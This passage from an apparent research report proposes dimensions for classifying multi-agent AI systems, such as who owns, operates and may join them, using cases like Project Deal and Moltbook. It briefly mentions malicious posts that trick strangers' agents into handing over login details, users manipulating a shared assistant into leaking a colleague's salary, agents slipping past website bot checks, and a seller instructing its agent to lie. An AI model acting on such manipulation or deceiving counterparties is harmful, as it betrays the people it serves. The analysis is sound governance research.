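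Researchers still use FIRE as a benchmark. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that witness reputation stops working when many witnesses leave, so FIRE has to depend mainly on references. In a system with high turnover, the shop would be left with evidence the haulier selected.

FIRE partly matches the Australian framework. Its rule for agents with the same owner is a form of trust from common ownership, and its signed references are a form of verification. But FIRE has no mediator, because Huynh and colleagues thought independently owned agents might refuse to rely on a central reputation service. Reid and colleagues base their whole federated tier on mediators. Online shopping supports their view, since millions of people buy from strangers on sites such as eBay and Amazon that collect ratings centrally.

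They disagree more about whether good behaviour is evidence that an agent is safe to deal with. FIRE uses an agent's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour. Reid and colleagues warn that a dishonest agent can easily manipulate its record, and advise organisations in open environments to treat every counterparty as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems. If the haulier completed ten $50 deliveries perfectly and then disappeared with $5,000 of furniture, FIRE would lower its score only after the theft. The haulier could also switch its agent to a worse model and keep the old score.

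Distrusting everyone equally is safer, but it doesn't help the shop choose between two hauliers. FIRE's approach therefore seems most useful in a marketplace that ties each agent to a known firm and can punish false ratings. Among strangers, a cap on the possible loss from each deal protects the shop better than a score. The shop can also use scores to choose a haulier and a cap to limit its losses if the choice is bad.

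### How organisations used agents in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents, and found two main uses. The first was internal work, such as coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program can check the result. Organisations had many such agents but rarely connected them by design. The exceptions were coding tools that start their own workers, and employees' agents that came across each other in shared documents, calendars or code. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents from different business functions through a protocol.

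The second use was serving outsiders, and organisations tightly limited the agents they used for this. Typical agents extracted information from submitted documents or answered customers' questions from approved material. Some services had several agents, but often only one was active at a time. For example, one agent might pass a customer's question and the whole conversation to a specialist agent, which left little room for misunderstanding between them. Most of the agent startups that Reid and colleagues knew of also sold tightly limited agents.

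Even their examples of agents that deal with other companies often have a person on one side. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with human suppliers. HappyRobot's agents agree prices with freight carriers, whose negotiators are also mostly human.

This is the best argument for the single-principal assumption. An organisation that runs several agents usually owns all of them, and its outward-facing agents were mostly built to deal with people, so a survey that ignores ownership would still describe most of what organisations have built.

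But a customer can now send an agent too. People use general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes for open-ended errands without needing a risk department's approval. Reid and colleagues report that such agents are starting to appear as users of companies' customer services. A company that thinks it has one agent talking to a person is then part of a system with two agents and two principals. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. Here, though, the customer's choice changes the tier, and the company may not notice.

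The company can't reliably find out, either. It could offer a separate entrance for agents, but an undeclared agent can use the entrance for people, and the puzzles that websites use to keep out software are increasingly easy for capable agents. Payment is a partial exception, because Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, shows the merchant and the banks that an agent made the purchase.

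The framework gives no count of customers' agents, so they may still be rare. But they show that the single-principal assumption is a better fit for the systems organisations design than for the interactions their agents may have.

### Limits of the framework

The report's account of industry practice in mid-2026 comes from a small, selected group. Its acknowledgements name ten people whom Reid and colleagues consulted, and it gives no figures for how many organisations fit each pattern. Those people may not know about every use in their own companies, and the consultations might have missed the production use that Agent2Agent's maintainers report.

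The framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so it leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the relatives' agents that plan a holiday. It also leaves out failures caused by a person who accepts shared rules and then breaks them, such as a seller who joins a marketplace and tells its agent to lie. But the risk of such sellers is one of the main reasons to care who owns an agent.

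Reid and colleagues chose which failures to include by the strength of current evidence, but did not estimate how often each one occurs. The framework can help a company decide what to check and whom to ask for help, but it can't help estimate how likely a particular deployment is to go wrong.

The single scale also combines several things, since a step from singular to federated governance usually changes who owns the agents, why they can rely on each other and whether their interests agree. The banks that share fraud patterns and the retailers that compete on price are in the same tier, so Reid and colleagues had to subdivide it by who sets the rules and whether the participants' interests agree. Project Deal fits even less well, because Anthropic deployed every agent, which makes the market singular governance, but it had 69 principals.

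## Which dimensions separate the cases

A classification can distinguish Project Deal from a coding team only if it records who the agents worked for, which the Australian framework's tiers do not. But every extra category makes a survey harder to write and use, so a new one has to add information that the others don't.

### Where the surveys' categories put the cases

Guo and colleagues describe communication partly by its paradigm (cooperative, competitive or debate) and partly by its structure. In a layered structure, agents mostly talk to those in adjacent levels. In a centralised one they go through a coordinator, and in a decentralised one they talk directly to each other. With a shared message pool, they publish messages for others to pick up. Guo and colleagues themselves put MetaGPT, the simulated software company, under shared message pools. The other placements below apply their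 definitions.

| System | Paradigm | Structure | Who can lose from a failure | Who can stop every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Cooperative | Shared message pool | The user | The user |
| Furniture shop and haulier, linked by A2A | Cooperative | Decentralised | Either firm | Nobody |
| Lisbon hotel booking | Cooperative | Layered | Traveller, travel firm or wholesaler | Nobody |
| Project Deal | Competitive | Shared message pool | Either party to a sale | Anthropic |
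| Magentic Marketplace | Competitive | Centralised | Nobody real | The researchers |
| Salesforce legal scenarios | Cooperative | Centralised | Nobody real; in practice, the client | The researchers |
| Salesforce contract talks | Competitive | Decentralised | Nobody real; in practice, buyer or seller | The researchers |
| Rival retailers' pricing agents in one marketplace | Competitive | No messages; agents react to prices | Shoppers and retailers | Nobody, though the marketplace can suspend sellers |
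| Moltbook | No good fit | Shared message pool | Owners of agents that read the posts | Nobody, though the site can block accounts |

MetaGPT, Project Deal and Moltbook all have a shared message pool, but a false message does different damage in each. In MetaGPT it spoils the user's own program, and the user can start again. In Project Deal it could make one colleague lose money to another, and Anthropic could step in. On Moltbook it could persuade a stranger's agent to give away login details. The stranger can switch off only their own agent, and the person behind the message can return with a new account.

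The Lisbon booking and the Salesforce legal scenarios are also close together, since both are cooperative and have a lead agent that asks others for help. A lost instruction in the legal team hurts the one client every agent works for, whereas in the booking it can leave one of three parties with a bill that another party caused.

The shared office assistant that Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested is not in the table because it is a single agent, and these categories describe relations between agents. Its users can still harm each other through it, for example by tricking it into revealing another user's salary.

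### Seven candidate dimensions

The earlier cases suggest seven dimensions that might separate these systems. The table below applies them to the same nine systems and the shared assistant. The A2A protocol has no row because only a particular system that uses it has principals and interests to record. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that A2A specifies how messages travel but has no rules on whether a negotiation is fair or hard to manipulate.

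For the simulations, the principals and interests are those in the scenario, but the operator is whoever actually ran the agents. The hand-offs include the principal's own instruction, and the number in brackets is how many hand-offs go to another principal's agent.

| System | Principals and authority | Operator; model maker | Who may join | Basis of trust | Principals' interests | Hand-offs | Who can see what |
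|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | One | The user; user's choice | Fixed team | Common ownership | Only one party | 5 (0) | The user sees everything |
| Shop and haulier | Two, neither above the other | Each firm; may differ | Depends on who can get a key | Contract, if any | Mixed | 2 (1) | Each sees its own agent and the shared messages |
| Lisbon booking | Three, none above another | Three companies; may differ | Each firm picks its supplier | Contracts | Mixed | 3 (2) | Each sees its own agent and the messages it receives |
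| Project Deal | 69, none above another | Anthropic; Anthropic | Anthropic's agents only | Mediator | Mixed | 1 (0) | Anthropic sees everything |
| Magentic Marketplace | Up to 400 | The researchers; several | Researchers' agents only | Mediator | Mixed | 1 (0) | The researchers see everything |
| Salesforce legal scenarios | One client | The researchers; several | Researchers' agents only | Common ownership | Only one party | 2 (0) | Each agent sees its own files |
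| Salesforce contract talks | Two, neither above the other | The researchers; several | Researchers' agents only | None before a deal | Mixed | 1 (0) | Each agent sees its own files |
| Retailers' pricing agents | Many, none above another | Each retailer; may differ | Any seller who accepts the terms | Mediator | Mixed | 1 (0) | The marketplace sees all prices |
| Moltbook | About 17,000 listed owners | Mostly each owner; varies | Anyone's agent | None | Unclear | 1 (0) | Everyone sees posts; owners see instructions |
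| Shared office assistant | Several, ranked by a stated rule | The employer; varies | Only one agent | The employer's rules | Varied by test | 1 (0) | The assistant sees all messages; users see their own |

Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace have nearly identical rows, but employees traded real belongings in Project Deal, while Magentic Marketplace is a simulation. A survey should therefore also mark which systems are simulations.

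### Three tests for keeping a dimension

A dimension must be codable, meaning a reader can determine a system's value on it from a public description such as a paper or product manual. It must also be independent, so that two systems can differ on it while matching on the others, and consequential, so that changing it changes which failures appear or who can correct them.

| Dimension | Codable | Independent | Consequential | Result |
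|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals and authority | Usually | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Model maker | Usually | Yes | Yes | Merge with existing categories for models |
| Admission | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Keep |
| Basis of trust | Usually | Only if operators differ | Yes | Keep for those systems |
| Incentive relation | Not for a whole system | Yes, with several principals | Probably | Doubtful; record it issue by issue |
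| Depth of sub-delegation | Rarely | Yes | Mainly between principals | Merge into a count of crossings |
| What each party can see | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Doubtful; record who has the full record |

### Several principals behind one agent

The number of principals doesn't depend on the number of operators. MetaGPT and Project Deal each have one operator, but MetaGPT has one principal and Project Deal has 69. It doesn't depend on the number of agents either, since one agent can serve several principals. Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave each simulated user a job, a level of authority and a private conversation with one shared assistant. Their tests of conflicting instructions had two to ten users, and their tests of protecting confidential information and arranging meetings had 216 scenarios each.

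The newest models did better than older ones but still had clear weaknesses. Zhipu AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the best average score but failed to arrange a fifth of the meetings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping secrets, but only 60.4 for giving authorised users what they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1 on the same two measures.

These scores alone can't show whether the number of principals caused the trouble. The single-organiser version of the meeting task, which the researchers ran with four models, is better evidence. In half of the scenarios, people stated their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant had to ask for some of it. The table gives the percentage of meetings arranged successfully.

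| Model | Several people, availability stated | Several people, some availability hidden | One organiser, availability stated | One organiser, some availability hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 59.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 50.9 | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9 | 70.7 | 90.3 | 85.9 |

Averaged over the four models, replacing several people with one organiser raised success by about 25 points, and hiding some of the availability lowered it by about 4. This is close to the four-way comparison that the Salesforce study lacked, although it involves one assistant and people who all want to meet. The organiser also had all the calendars in one place, so part of the 25-point gain may come from having fewer sources to consult. Success also depended on the model that played the users, falling by 3 to 28 points with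 a weaker one.

Authority among the principals belongs in the same dimension, but a coder shouldn't infer it from job titles. In one variant of the instruction tests, the most junior person usually had the highest authority, and the prompt stated that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. A coder who assumes that the chief executive always outranks the engineer could misjudge authority in the same way.

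A coder must also separate principals from counterparties, the outsiders an agent deals with. Li and Shi argue that research on agents mostly covers settings with one user, some tools and a shared goal, which leaves out anyone the agent has to protect its user from. In their examples, a procurement agent that bargains with a vendor has one principal and one counterparty. An agent that mediates between two employees might have both employees as principals, or only the company.

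Papers' own labels can mislead. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, count their legal scenarios as having separate principals, though most involve a single client. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tests three agent roles that act for two principals, but one model decides where each task goes. The paper acknowledges that it uses "multi-agent" to mean a workflow with several roles, not open-ended interaction between several models.

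The same failure can also have different consequences depending on the number of principals. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Salesforce study, pairs of agents talked to each other in sales and advice scenarios. Agents often dropped their role and mirrored the other side, in up to 70% of conversations for some combinations of model and task. This happened in conversations of seven or more turns, and requiring structured replies cut the rate to 9%. If one company owns both agents, it loses the work done in that conversation and can require structured replies from both. If the buyer and seller are separate principals, a buyer whose agent starts to talk like the seller may pay too much, and can change only its own agent's instructions.

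### Operators, admission and trust

Who operates an agent is easy to record and usually determines who can correct a failure. The model maker's identity is often public too, but it matters differently. In a footnote, Reid and colleagues treat a company and the vendor that runs its model as joint deployers of one agent, so the vendor doesn't count as another party to the interaction.

The choice of model affects which errors agents share. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using models from different makers therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Bădică and colleagues sort systems by whether all agents run on the same model. That category could also record who made each model, and a note on whether different principals have unequal models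 would cover the problem in Project Deal.

Who may join is the easiest dimension to code, because the answer is normally on the registration page or in the experimental design. It depends partly on who operates the agents, since outsiders can't bring their own agents to a system in which one party runs them all. With several operators, admission can be open or closed. The shop and the haulier could deal by invitation or let any customer sign up.

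Admission also determines what a company can test beforehand. According to Reid and colleagues, organisations that know each other can bring their agents together in a shared test environment. If the participants are unknown, a company has to simulate them itself, and the results depend on how well it guesses what strangers' agents will be like. Open admission also let one person register accounts in bulk on Moltbook.

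When one party operates the whole system, the basis of trust does little to separate the cases. Agents that work for one principal rely on common ownership, and agents that work for different principals rely on the operator as mediator. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* similarly treats agents in a centrally controlled system as trusting each other, and focuses on problems such as spreading errors and wasted computing resources.

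When agents have different operators, the basis of trust has to be recorded separately from the admission rule, because two systems with the same rule can offer very different protection. Anyone's agent could join Moltbook, and any seller who accepts the terms can join an online marketplace, but only the marketplace's terms give its members a way to settle disputes. In the simulated online shop, seller deposits reduced false claims, which also suggests that such rules matter.

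### Interests, delegation and visibility

Among the ten systems compared, nearly all those with more than one principal have mixed interests, so a single entry for each system's interests separates few cases. Recording the issues on which the parties agree or disagree is more useful, but it takes longer, and a short description of a system may not give enough detail to do it.

The evidence that conflicting interests cause failures is also weaker than it first looks. In tests by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, nearly every model followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 86% to 62%. But re-running the scenarios with only one user showed that the ones with disagreements were also harder in other ways.

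| Model | Fall in accuracy from agreement to conflict, all users present | Fall on the same two sets of scenarios, one user present |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 points | 20.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 points | 8.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 points | None; accuracy rose by 4.3 points |

For the two stronger models, most or all of the fall in performance remained when there was nobody left to disagree. Disagreement seems to explain most of the fall for the two weaker models. Interests still affect who gains from a failure, but this experiment can't support a general claim that conflict makes agents perform worse.

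The depth of sub-delegation is hard to code because it can change with every job, and outsiders often can't see it. The furniture shop may never learn that the haulier's agent hired a subcontractor. Depth matters most where a task passes to another principal's agent. MetaGPT has more hand-offs than the Lisbon booking, but one user bears the loss at all of MetaGPT's. A survey can therefore count only the hand-offs between principals, and write "unknown" where a system's description doesn't cover them.

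*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* studies delegation while holding the principals constant. Its main study ran 2,304 episodes under six arrangements, which differed in what the agent was told about the rules and whether software could block a forbidden hand-off. But a task ended once it reached a capable specialist, so the study can't show the effect of longer chains of delegation.

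What each party can see depends partly on who operates the agents. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation's logs and monitoring stay on its own side unless the organisations build something to combine them. Visibility can also differ within one organisation. In the Salesforce legal scenarios, colleagues who served one client could not open each other's files. Visibility affects who can detect an error, but few descriptions list everything each party can inspect. It is easier to establish who has a complete record, which is Anthropic for Project Deal and nobody for the Lisbon booking.

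### Whether owners and interests always go together

It is mostly true that agents with one owner don't have conflicting interests, because there is only one principal's interest to consider. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that a sub-agent may still pursue something its owner doesn't want, but that is a question about the agent's loyalty. This partly supports the objection that a survey needn't record both ownership and interests, which also assumes that agents with different owners will have conflicting interests.

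The first half is wrong, since the examples Reid and colleagues give for their federated tier all involve several organisations or people.

| | Interests mostly agree | Interests diverge |
|---|---|---|
| The participants agree the rules themselves | Contributors' coding agents on a shared open-source project | A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent under a standing agreement |
| A mediator sets the rules | Trusted customers' agents that use an insurer's claims service | Retailers' pricing agents in a marketplace |

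Some of these cases are still partly hypothetical, but contributors to open-source projects already use their own coding agents on the same code. The agents can interfere with each other even when the contributors want the same results, and better coordination would help the contributors more than protection against cheating.

### Whether "competition" already covers the difference

Surveys have a category for competition, but it does not always separate a market from a team. Tran and colleagues use it for LEGO, a system in which one model explains why something happened, another criticises the explanation, and the pair refine it together. Both models work on one answer for one user, so the category includes criticism within a team.

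The label also leads to advice that applies only when all the agents have one owner. Tran and colleagues recommend that designers make sure competition stays constructive and supports the system's overall goals. The designer of LEGO can do that by rewriting the critic's instructions. Two retailers on a marketplace share no overall goal, and neither can edit the other's agent. The marketplace can set limits for both, but then the useful information is who runs the marketplace and what its terms allow.

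Surveys could keep the category and also record whether a designer assigned the sides or the parties brought their own interests. This would distinguish the retailers from LEGO but not from Project Deal. In both Project Deal and the retailers' case, the interests belong to real people or firms, and only the operators differ.

### Whether three tiers are enough

Seven dimensions also produce too many combinations for a useful grid. If principals, operators and admission each have two possible values, trust has four, and interests, delegation and visibility have three each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 864 combinations. Ten systems could fill at most ten of them, so most of the grid would be empty.

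The objection is a good reason not to use all seven dimensions as a grid. The three dimensions to keep in every case (one or several principals, one or several operators, closed or open admission) already give eight combinations. Two are impossible, because an open system must allow more than one operator. The ten systems cover four of the remaining six.

| | One operator, closed | Several operators, closed | Several operators, open |
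|---|---|---|---|
| One principal | MetaGPT; Salesforce legal scenarios | None of the ten | None of the ten |
| Several principals | Project Deal; Magentic Marketplace; Salesforce contract talks; shared assistant | Lisbon booking; shop and haulier, if by invitation | Moltbook; retailers' agents; shop and haulier, if anyone can sign up |

Cases that fit the two empty cells are easy to imagine. A baker might hire agents from a bookkeeping firm and a delivery firm, or have an agent pick helpers from a public directory. The baker would be the only principal in both cases, provided the hired agents served no one else.

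Three tiers are still easier to use than this grid, and may be enough for a company that only wants to know which controls it can apply. A survey author can also work out the tier from the other answers. One operator means singular governance, several operators under shared rules means federated governance, and several without shared rules means an open environment. But nobody could tell from the label "singular governance" that Project Deal had 69 principals, so it is better for a survey to record the details and add the tier than to record the tier alone.

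### Systems that change class

A system can also move from one class to another while it runs. Reid and colleagues list Claude Code as an example of singular governance. They later include it among agents that already operate in open environments, because on long coding jobs it can reach outside services that nobody has vetted. Each description is correct for some jobs, so a fixed label for the product would sometimes be wrong.

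The solution is to classify a particular set-up and record each of its links. According to Reid and colleagues, the central variable for governance is the boundary that a link crosses. Five coding agents with one owner have ten possible links between them. If one agent hires an outside testing agent, ten of the eleven links still have the same owner at both ends, and that owner can still read and correct everything that passes over them. The eleventh link needs a separate entry that records the outside agent's operator and the basis for trust.

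This entry applies only when there is an agent at the other end. A weather service that returns a temperature is a tool, and calling it doesn't add a principal to the system, although a hacked tool can still cause harm. Often the developer won't know whether the other end is an agent or a tool. The coder can then record the link as unknown, along with the event that could change the class, such as permission to contact outside services.

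### A short coding form

A survey author could fill in the following form for each system from published material alone. Before anyone relies on the form, two people should separately fill it in for the same sample of systems and compare their answers, since disagreement would show which questions are too vague. The answers here are for the real run of Project Deal, based on Anthropic's description.

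| Question | Answer for Project Deal |
|---|---|
| Is this a real system or a simulation? | Real; employees exchanged their own belongings |
| Whom does each agent act for? | One of 69 employees |
| Can any principal overrule another? | No, not over a purchase or sale |
| Who runs the agents and can stop them? | Anthropic runs all of them |
| Who decides which agents take part? | Anthropic; employees could volunteer but not bring agents, so the system was closed |
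| If there are several operators, why can they rely on each other? | Not needed; Anthropic ran both sides and guaranteed the trades |
| On which issues do the principals agree, and on which do they disagree? | Both sides can gain from a sale; they disagree about the price |
| How many hand-offs go to another principal's agent? | None; the agents bargained but didn't delegate tasks to each other |
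| Who has a complete record? | Anthropic |
| Do all principals have the same model? | Yes in the real run; no in two of the parallel runs |
| What would change these answers? | Letting employees enter agents that they run themselves |

The last answer would change four others. There would be several operators, parties unknown to Anthropic's software could supply the agents, Anthropic might no longer have a complete record, and the employees would need a reason to trust agents their employer didn't run. The answer about whom each agent acts for would stay the same.
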